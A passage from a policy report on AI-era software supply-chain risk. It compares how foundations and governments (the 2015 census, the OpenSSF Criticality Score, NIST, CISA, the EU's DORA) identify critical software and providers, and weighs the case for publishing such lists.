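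Proofs would do little against a stolen publishing account. The attacker could release a new version that the proof doesn't cover, and people would install it unless something checked the proof first. AI is therefore likely to help defenders more against accidental flaws than against compromises.

Over the longer term, the ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, and the National Academies think it could if people invest enough in defence. Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has searched the existing code. That seems plausible for a mature library that rarely changes, but AI now also writes a lot of new code, which will need searching too.

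### Whether large cascades are becoming more likely

The most common reply to the alarm about AI is that attackers use very few of the flaws people find. According to Garrity of VulnCheck, the number of newly exploited flaws equaled 2.7% of the number recorded in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen, also from VulnCheck, reported in November that the share was steady at about 1.4%.

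If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. If the share was still 1.4% in mid-November, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 flaws that year, with 495 in the first six months and about 900 in the next four and a half. But Talos found that the share had fallen from a year earlier. Recorded flaws were up 105%, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws were up 37%. The number of exploited flaws is therefore probably rising, but much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

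Garrity concludes that AI's effects have been real but modest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives more cause for concern, finding that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. They had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic by November. These figures show that flaws defenders find and report with AI aren't unusually dangerous. They show little about flaws that attackers find with AI, because nobody credits those to a model and many are never reported.

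These counts also treat all flaws alike. Log4Shell and a flaw in a website add-on with a few hundred users would each add one to the total. The counts leave out most compromises of otherwise sound packages, because a stolen account isn't a flaw in the code. A catastrophic cascade could therefore happen in a year when the number of exploited flaws stays level, and that number could double in a year with no such cascade.

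No comparable series exists for large cascades, and they are too rare for a single year to reveal a trend. Watts's model also suggests that a run of quiet years would be weak evidence that the risk is low. The case for expecting more large cascades rests mostly on reasoning. More people can now attempt attacks that used to require rare skills, and the components they could hit are still shared and slow to repair. Even if attackers chose their targets carelessly, more attempts would raise the chance of hitting something important.

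The argument seems right to the extent that AI helps attackers more than defenders at the components whose compromise would cascade. It probably does now, but that could change within a few years.

The ESRB describes another way attacks could cause large damage, without any cascade or central component. The financial system copes with attacks because they rarely succeed and seldom overlap. If cheap, automated attacks hit many institutions separately in the same week, the combined disruption could exceed what the system can absorb.

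### Whether ranking components still helps

If attacks take so little effort that attackers can target everything, ranking components might seem pointless. The ESRB raises a version of this problem for banks, which normally rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and potential harm, fix the worst ones quickly and leave the rest for later. This stops working when too many flaws are severe. Assessing each flaw also takes time, and attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so low-ranked flaws are not safe to leave.

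There is good reason to think that easier attacks make a ranking of components more useful. A component's reach has been a poor guide to whether it is attacked, partly because some components are much harder to attack than others. If AI makes them all easy to attack, that difference shrinks and the potential damage matters more.

In a hypothetical example, package A has 10,000 dependents and a 1% chance of compromise in a given year, because its maintainers are careful. Package B has 100 dependents and a 20% chance. The expected number of affected dependents is 100 for A and 20 for B, so A matters five times as much. If AI raises the chance to 50% for both, the expected numbers become 5,000 and 50, and A matters a hundred times as much.

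The same example shows why protecting only the top of the ranking isn't enough. If there are a thousand packages like B, with no dependents in common, together they account for 50,000 expected victims, ten times as many as A. Nobody can review a thousand obscure packages by hand, so these packages need defences that work for every package, such as a delay before installing new releases. A ranking is useful for work that people must do one component at a time, such as checking code or helping an exhausted maintainer.

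That kind of work is scarce, which is the other reason to rank components. Anthropic's outside reviewers first check the flaws that look most severe. Severity describes how bad a flaw is for the software that contains it, not how much software contains it, so reviewers could check a severe flaw in a rarely used program before a moderate one in a library that half the packages in a registry rely on. A component's rank also lasts longer than a flaw's, so a team can rank its components once and use the ranking for hundreds of flaws.

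### The cryptography beneath the packages

Even a perfect ranking of packages would miss some of what they share, such as cryptographic algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said that the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

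A package graph can't represent a weakness like this. If ten libraries in different programming languages, each written by different people, all use the same encryption method, a weakness in that method would affect all ten at once. The graph would show ten packages that don't depend on one another, but not the method they share, because manifests don't list mathematical methods as dependencies.

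The graph would also be misleading about whether the libraries can replace one another. A developer could switch libraries if one of the ten had an ordinary bug, but a flaw in the method makes the other nine useless as substitutes, even though they share no code, maintainers or suppliers. No maintainer can solve the problem alone by publishing a corrected version, because the programs at both ends of a connection have to support the new method.

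The announcement supports the claim that AI makes flaws easier to find, including in foundations that experts have studied for a long time. As far as anyone has said publicly, defenders found these flaws before attackers did. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before the public, restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with such attacks. But they pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

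Repair will still be slow. The two companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for the most critical systems. They knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, and most organisations that rely on the same cryptography don't yet know where their systems use it.

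## How foundations and governments decide what to protect

Several foundations and governments keep lists of the software, companies or services they consider critical. Most compile these lists by counting what they can observe, such as activity in a code repository or the number of banks that use a supplier, and rely on human judgement for the rest. Few start from a dependency graph.

### The 2015 census

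In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on and very few people maintained. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, then looked for other libraries in the same position. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Census I Whitepaper*, scored packages from the Debian version of Linux, and a small team reviewed them by hand.

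In the 2015 open source census, a project got up to five points, the most for any single factor, if nobody had contributed to it in the past year. It got up to three for previously reported flaws, and one or two each for factors such as popularity or being written in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares the resulting list of 428 projects with what happened over the next ten years.

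The highest-ranked entries on the census list were good choices. The first was a parser (a program that reads a data format) whose maintenance had almost stopped. The census led to funding for it, and it now has active maintainers. Several others in the top quarter later turned out to have the kind of flaw the census was looking for. Nesbitt thinks that assigning a security engineer to each of the top 50 would have caught real problems.

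XZ Utils was on row 254, with 6 of 13 possible points. The reviewer wrote that it was vital, that a flaw in it could be very serious, and that only a few people worked on it. It got no points for neglect because it had five recorded contributors in the past year, although in practice one person was doing the work. The summary published with Wheeler and Khakimov's paper still counts XZ Utils among the riskiest projects. That is consistent with its score if the reviewers singled it out by hand, but a funder working down the list by score would have run out of money long before row 254.

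The team also limited its candidates to Debian packages above a certain popularity and some it added itself, which left out two programs that control administrator rights on Linux. Both turned out to have had serious flaws for about a decade.

### The Criticality Score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation, automated the job with a program that gives any project a score from 0 (least critical) to 1 (most critical). The programmer Rob Pike devised the formula, which the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives as

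C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

where

- C is the project's score;
- Sᵢ is the value of one signal, such as the number of contributors;
- αᵢ is the weight of that signal;
- Tᵢ is a threshold above which the signal earns no further credit.

The logarithms make the first few of anything count the most. A project with 70 contributors gets half as much credit for them as one with 5,000. The Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score*, the documentation for the program, lists ten signals and their default settings:

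| Signal | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the project | 1 | 120 months |
| Time since the last update | −1 | 120 months |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations the contributors belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits per week over the past year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues (problem reports and requests) closed in the past 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated in the past 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
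| Comments per issue in the past 90 days | 1 | 15 |
| Mentions of the project in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 |

Only the last signal, a count of mentions, is meant to measure dependence directly. The documentation describes this method as "hack-ish" but notes that it works for languages such as C, which have no package graph. Six of the other nine signals measure how busy the project is.

Two hypothetical projects are both ten years old and were updated today. One has no mentions but reaches the threshold on every other signal, and it scores 0.88. The other has 500,000 mentions but a single contributor and almost no other activity, and it scores 0.41. A small, widely used library with little development activity would therefore rank well below a busy project that nobody uses.

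A lack of contributors raised a project's score in the 2015 census because it suggested risk, but it lowers a project's Criticality Score because it suggests that the project isn't important. Each choice makes sense for what the score measures, but a neglected and essential library needs a high rating for both risk and importance, and the Criticality Score alone would tend to rank it too low.

Users can change the weights (OpenSSF, 2023), so two organisations can get different rankings from the same data. The documentation gives a reason for each default signal but no test of whether the scores match the harm that a project's failure would cause.

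#### Projects the data leaves out

The published scores cover only projects on GitHub, and the tool that collects them looks for repositories with a minimum number of stars. Nesbitt's *the mismeasure of open source* (2026) cites research that found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between 2019 and 2024, so some projects may be included because they bought stars. Other projects are developed elsewhere and have only a copy on GitHub. GitHub doesn't flag these copies, and a scoring program will count the lack of discussion there as a lack of interest.

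Nesbitt's main complaint about criticality scores is that they treat missing data as zero. A dashboard using his own index once reported 10,467 downloads of curl in a year. The number was right for the few channels that report downloads, but curl has roughly 20 billion installations. If the dashboard had shown "unknown" instead, readers could have seen that data was missing rather than taking the small number as a finding.

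These errors tend to affect the same projects, which makes them more serious than if they were independent. An old C library probably has few recorded dependents and rarely changes. Its developers probably discuss code on a mailing list, and its maintainer is probably paid by an employer that no public file mentions. A scoring system may therefore mark the library as little used, inactive and unfunded. Much of the software that people built these scores to find is like this.

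### Counting what companies run

For later editions of the census, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard instead asked companies that scan software for security flaws and licence problems what they found in their customers' applications. The third edition, published in December 2024, used more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies. It lists the 500 most used packages separately for npm and for everything else, with and without indirect dependencies.

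Unlike package reach, this counts private applications, so a library that no public package depends on can still rank highly.

The census has its own gaps. In *Now available*, which announces the edition he co-wrote, Wheeler (2024) describes the census as an attempt to find the most popular open-source software. He warns that it undercounts system packages because scanners often don't treat them as part of the application. XZ Utils is a system package. The census also leaves out companies that don't pay for scanning, and they may well use different software from those that do.

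A package's popularity inside applications is also not the same as the harm its failure would cause. The census counts a package that formats dates the same way as one that checks passwords. Being listed creates no duties and brings no automatic help.

### Critical software in the United States

The US government's definition of critical software ignores popularity altogether. In May 2021, months after the discovery that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define the term. NIST's answer covers any software that does at least one of the following:

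- runs with elevated privileges or manages them;
- has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources;
- controls access to data or to the systems that run physical equipment;
- performs a function critical to trust, such as protecting a network;
- operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Software also counts if it depends directly on a component that meets one of these tests. NIST listed 11 categories as a starting point, including operating systems, web browsers, backup software and programs that protect individual computers. Federal agencies had to identify which of these products they used and apply a set of security measures, such as strong logins for administrators and prompt patching.

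This is the only one of the public methods designed mainly around compromise. It is based on how much power an attacker would gain by controlling the software, so it includes security programs like CrowdStrike's but would not include left-pad on its own, however many projects used it.

The definition doesn't rank anything, though. An operating system on a billion machines and one on a few hundred are both critical software. It also handles small libraries poorly, because its dependency rule covers software that relies on a privileged component but not the libraries that the component relies on. XZ Utils, a file compression library, has none of the five features, so it would count only as part of an operating system that contained it, and an agency could secure every product on its inventory without learning that the library mattered.

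### Systemically important entities

The US has spent two decades trying to list its most important physical and digital infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security began with 160 key assets in 2003 and asked the states for nominations. By 2006 its database had 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually.

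In 2007 Congress required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. Officials later judged nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and harm to national security. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier.

Unlike any of the software scores, this test measures consequences directly, but someone has to predict them. Several states said they lacked the expertise to model how their infrastructure would fail, and some stopped taking part. Nine of 12 officials and all ten infrastructure representatives asked about the programme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, doubted its usefulness, according to MeriTalk.

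#### From assets to organisations

In April 2024, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to identify "systemically important entities", organisations that control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant and cascading harm to security, the economy or public health. The idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study cyber defence, and from a 2013 executive order that required a similar list.

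The agencies responsible for each sector, such as energy or water, contribute their own risk assessments and can propose organisations for the list. The government uses the list to help decide which companies to help first, and regulators consider it where appropriate. The memorandum mentions dependencies and cascades several times, but the stated test for the list doesn't include substitutability.

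CISA started work on the list soon afterwards, but in April 2025 it told GAO that it had paused the memorandum while the new administration reviewed its policies. It expected final guidance no earlier than June 2026.

By November 2026 CISA was working from a list of about 100 companies, though it's unclear whether these are the systemically important entities of the 2024 memorandum. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reports that a government working group first identified companies that provide the functions most important to the economy, public health and defence. CISA then gave priority to those that hostile states and other attackers seemed to value, based on five or six years of intelligence, including evidence of where attackers had already gained a foothold.

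Package rankings don't account for what attackers want, and intelligence about attackers helps correct this. But the evidence shows what attackers wanted in the past, when attacking some targets took skills that few people had. If AI makes those skills easier to acquire, attackers may become interested in companies they used to leave alone.

CISA also knows that the problem extends beyond 100 companies. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, gave the hypothetical example of an important port, where the agency would talk to the operator and to its energy and telecommunications providers. By interviewing these companies, CISA would trace transitive dependencies, and it should find connections missing from public data, provided that the companies know about them.

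### Critical technology providers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to technology suppliers of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Three EU supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, decide which suppliers are critical. They use the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, and they consider four things:

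- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure;
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system;
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace, including whether real alternatives exist and how difficult it would be to move data to one.

Later rules set numerical thresholds for some of these, such as whether a supplier serves at least a tenth of the firms of a given type. The authorities published their first list in November 2025, with 19 companies, mostly in cloud computing, data centres, telecommunications, financial data and business IT services.

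Once a company is designated, one of the three authorities becomes its lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A company that doesn't cooperate with the overseer's requests faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using it. Designated companies also pay for their own oversight.

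DORA is the only one of these schemes whose published test includes substitutability. Financial firms are least able to assess this criterion, since a bank may not know how long it would take to change cloud providers until it tries. DORA also focuses mainly on direct suppliers and relies on registers that may miss open-source components further down the chain. CrowdStrike wasn't on DORA's first list, despite the outage it caused in 2024.

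### How the methods compare

| Method | Dependence | Consequence | Substitutes | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 census | No, only popularity | Partly, through exposure to untrusted data | No | Yes |
| Criticality Score | Mentions in commit messages | No | No | Yes |
| Third census | Yes, in scanned applications | No | No | Yes |
| US critical software | One step | Yes, through privileges | No | The definition and categories |
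| Systemically important entities | Yes, by assessment | Yes | Not in the stated test | No |
| EU critical providers | Yes, by share and importance of firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software lists are better at showing how much other systems depend on a component, while the government lists are better at showing how much harm its failure would cause. This is probably because of the data available. Anyone can download package manifests, but only a regulator can make a bank disclose its contracts, and judging how bad a program's failure would be for a hospital requires knowing what the hospital uses it for.

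None of the six lists includes publishing accounts, so none would group the packages that one stolen account could alter. All six would also miss a cryptographic method that many unrelated libraries share. Package registries have come closest to protecting accounts, by requiring stronger logins.

### What the help has achieved

#### Stronger logins

In July 2022 PyPI labelled the most downloaded 1% of its projects, about 3,500, as critical and announced that their maintainers would have to use two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key. PyPI offered many of these maintainers free keys. npm had introduced a similar rule earlier that year, starting with the maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents.

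The rule probably stops the simplest attacks. In 2018, an attacker got into eslint-scope with the stolen credentials of a maintainer who had reused a password and had no second factor. But the maintainer of debug and chalk had a second factor in September 2025, and attackers used a fake message to persuade him to enter his code on their website. Worms such as ChainDrop steal credentials that already permit publishing, so they don't need to log in. Nobody can count the attacks that the rule prevented, because most of them would have left no trace.

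Some maintainers resented the label because they were volunteers who hadn't asked for it. One deleted his PyPI package and published it again to escape the rule, which temporarily removed old versions that other projects needed. PyPI later required two-factor authentication from everyone by the end of 2023, so it no longer needed its list of critical projects for that purpose. A universal rule probably makes more sense than a list when a protection takes so little to add to each account.

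#### Funding and audits

The best evidence that funding works is the parser at the top of the 2015 census, which received money and recovered. Another parser, on row 148, had a fairly high score of 8 because few people worked on it, but it never got that help. Its only maintainer stepped down in 2025, having already said he would stop handling confidential security reports because the unpaid work took too much time. The two cases show that even a good list achieves little if nobody acts on it, but they can't show how much difference the money made, because funding wasn't assigned at random.

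Researchers can't easily compare funded projects with unfunded ones either, because much of the funding isn't public. According to Nesbitt, the most common arrangement for critical infrastructure is an employer paying a maintainer to work on it, followed by support contracts, and neither appears in public data. Studies like the comparison of support programmes on PyPI therefore cover a small part of the funding projects receive.

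Audits are hard to evaluate for a different reason. A successful audit makes a project look less safe, because the flaws it finds appear in public catalogues. Nesbitt notes that heavily examined projects such as OpenSSL have hundreds of recorded flaws, while a parser that nobody has looked at since 2014 may have none and be more dangerous. Another parser, the one that recovered after 2015, went on to have a long series of recorded flaws. A funder who judged audits by the number of flaws recorded afterwards would conclude that they do harm. The number of flaws that maintainers have fixed is a fairer measure, and Project Glasswing shows that audits can easily find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

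#### Government help

The US government uses its older list of critical assets to help decide which states get preparedness grants, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). This gives states a reason to nominate assets that aren't especially critical.

CISA is now a much smaller agency. Montgomery (2026), a former executive director of the Solarium Commission, testified to Congress in April 2026 that it was operating at less than half its capacity. In September it ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators. An industry representative quoted in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) blamed severe budget cuts. Concentrating on about 100 companies may be the sensible response to having fewer staff, but it leaves less help for a small water utility that will never make the list.

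Andersen says the talks with the 100 companies have been productive and include planning how to isolate systems and recover them after an attack. No results are public. Oversight of the EU's 19 providers is too recent to judge.

### Whether to publish the lists

The 2024 memorandum states that the public will not have access to the list of systemically important entities. It gives no reason, but officials objected to the release of an earlier list in December 2010, when WikiLeaks published a diplomatic cable naming foreign sites the US considered vital, including undersea cables, mines and drug factories. A State Department spokesman said that this amounted to giving al-Qaeda a list of targets. WikiLeaks replied that the cable contained nothing about the sites' exact locations, security measures or weaknesses.

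A list of critical components would be less useful to an attacker who could work out its contents alone. For open-source packages, an attacker could work out nearly everything, because the manifests and download counts are public. Keeping the Criticality Score secret would therefore inconvenience defenders more than a capable attacker.

It's different for companies, whose contracts and internal systems are private. The Congressional Research Service describes how Allied planners in the Second World War tried to identify the industrial sites whose destruction would cripple the Axis economy. They struggled to find truly critical ones, and bombing raids that hit their targets often achieved less than expected because the economy adapted. A list compiled by the target's own government, with access to its companies' records, would have helped them greatly. AI may narrow this difference, since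 it can search contracts, job advertisements and outage notices far faster than people can.

Officials have two further reasons for secrecy. CISA's current list partly reflects intelligence about hostile states, so publishing it would reveal to those states which of their interests the US had noticed. Companies are also more willing to discuss their weaknesses in confidence. The US legal framework that protected such discussions ended in 2025, which experts and infrastructure operators criticized. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported a proposed replacement in July 2026.

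The argument for publishing these lists is that people can use and correct them. OpenSSF publishes its scores so that others can help secure the projects that the open-source community depends on. A hospital can also prepare more easily for losing a supplier if it knows that hundreds of other hospitals would be looking for a replacement at the same time.

Public data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Nesbitt could check the 2015 census ten years later, notice which programs were missing, and see that a reviewer's warning about XZ Utils had not affected its score. Secret lists get some scrutiny too. Government auditors found the petting zoos, and GAO has examined the classified list several times. But auditors visit only occasionally and can't know everything about every industry.

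Publishing the test as well as the list has the drawback that people can aim for a particular score. Nesbitt expects projects to turn on features that raise their security rating if funding depends on the rating, whether or not those features make the software safer. A company that wanted to avoid the EU's oversight might similarly try to stay just under a threshold.

The EU publishes the names of its critical providers and the criteria for choosing them, but not the registers that show which banks rely on which supplier and for what. Publishing the names is hard to avoid when being named carries legal duties that a provider's customers need to know about. An attacker would learn little from the names, since it is already well known that banks use the largest cloud companies, but would learn much more from the registers.
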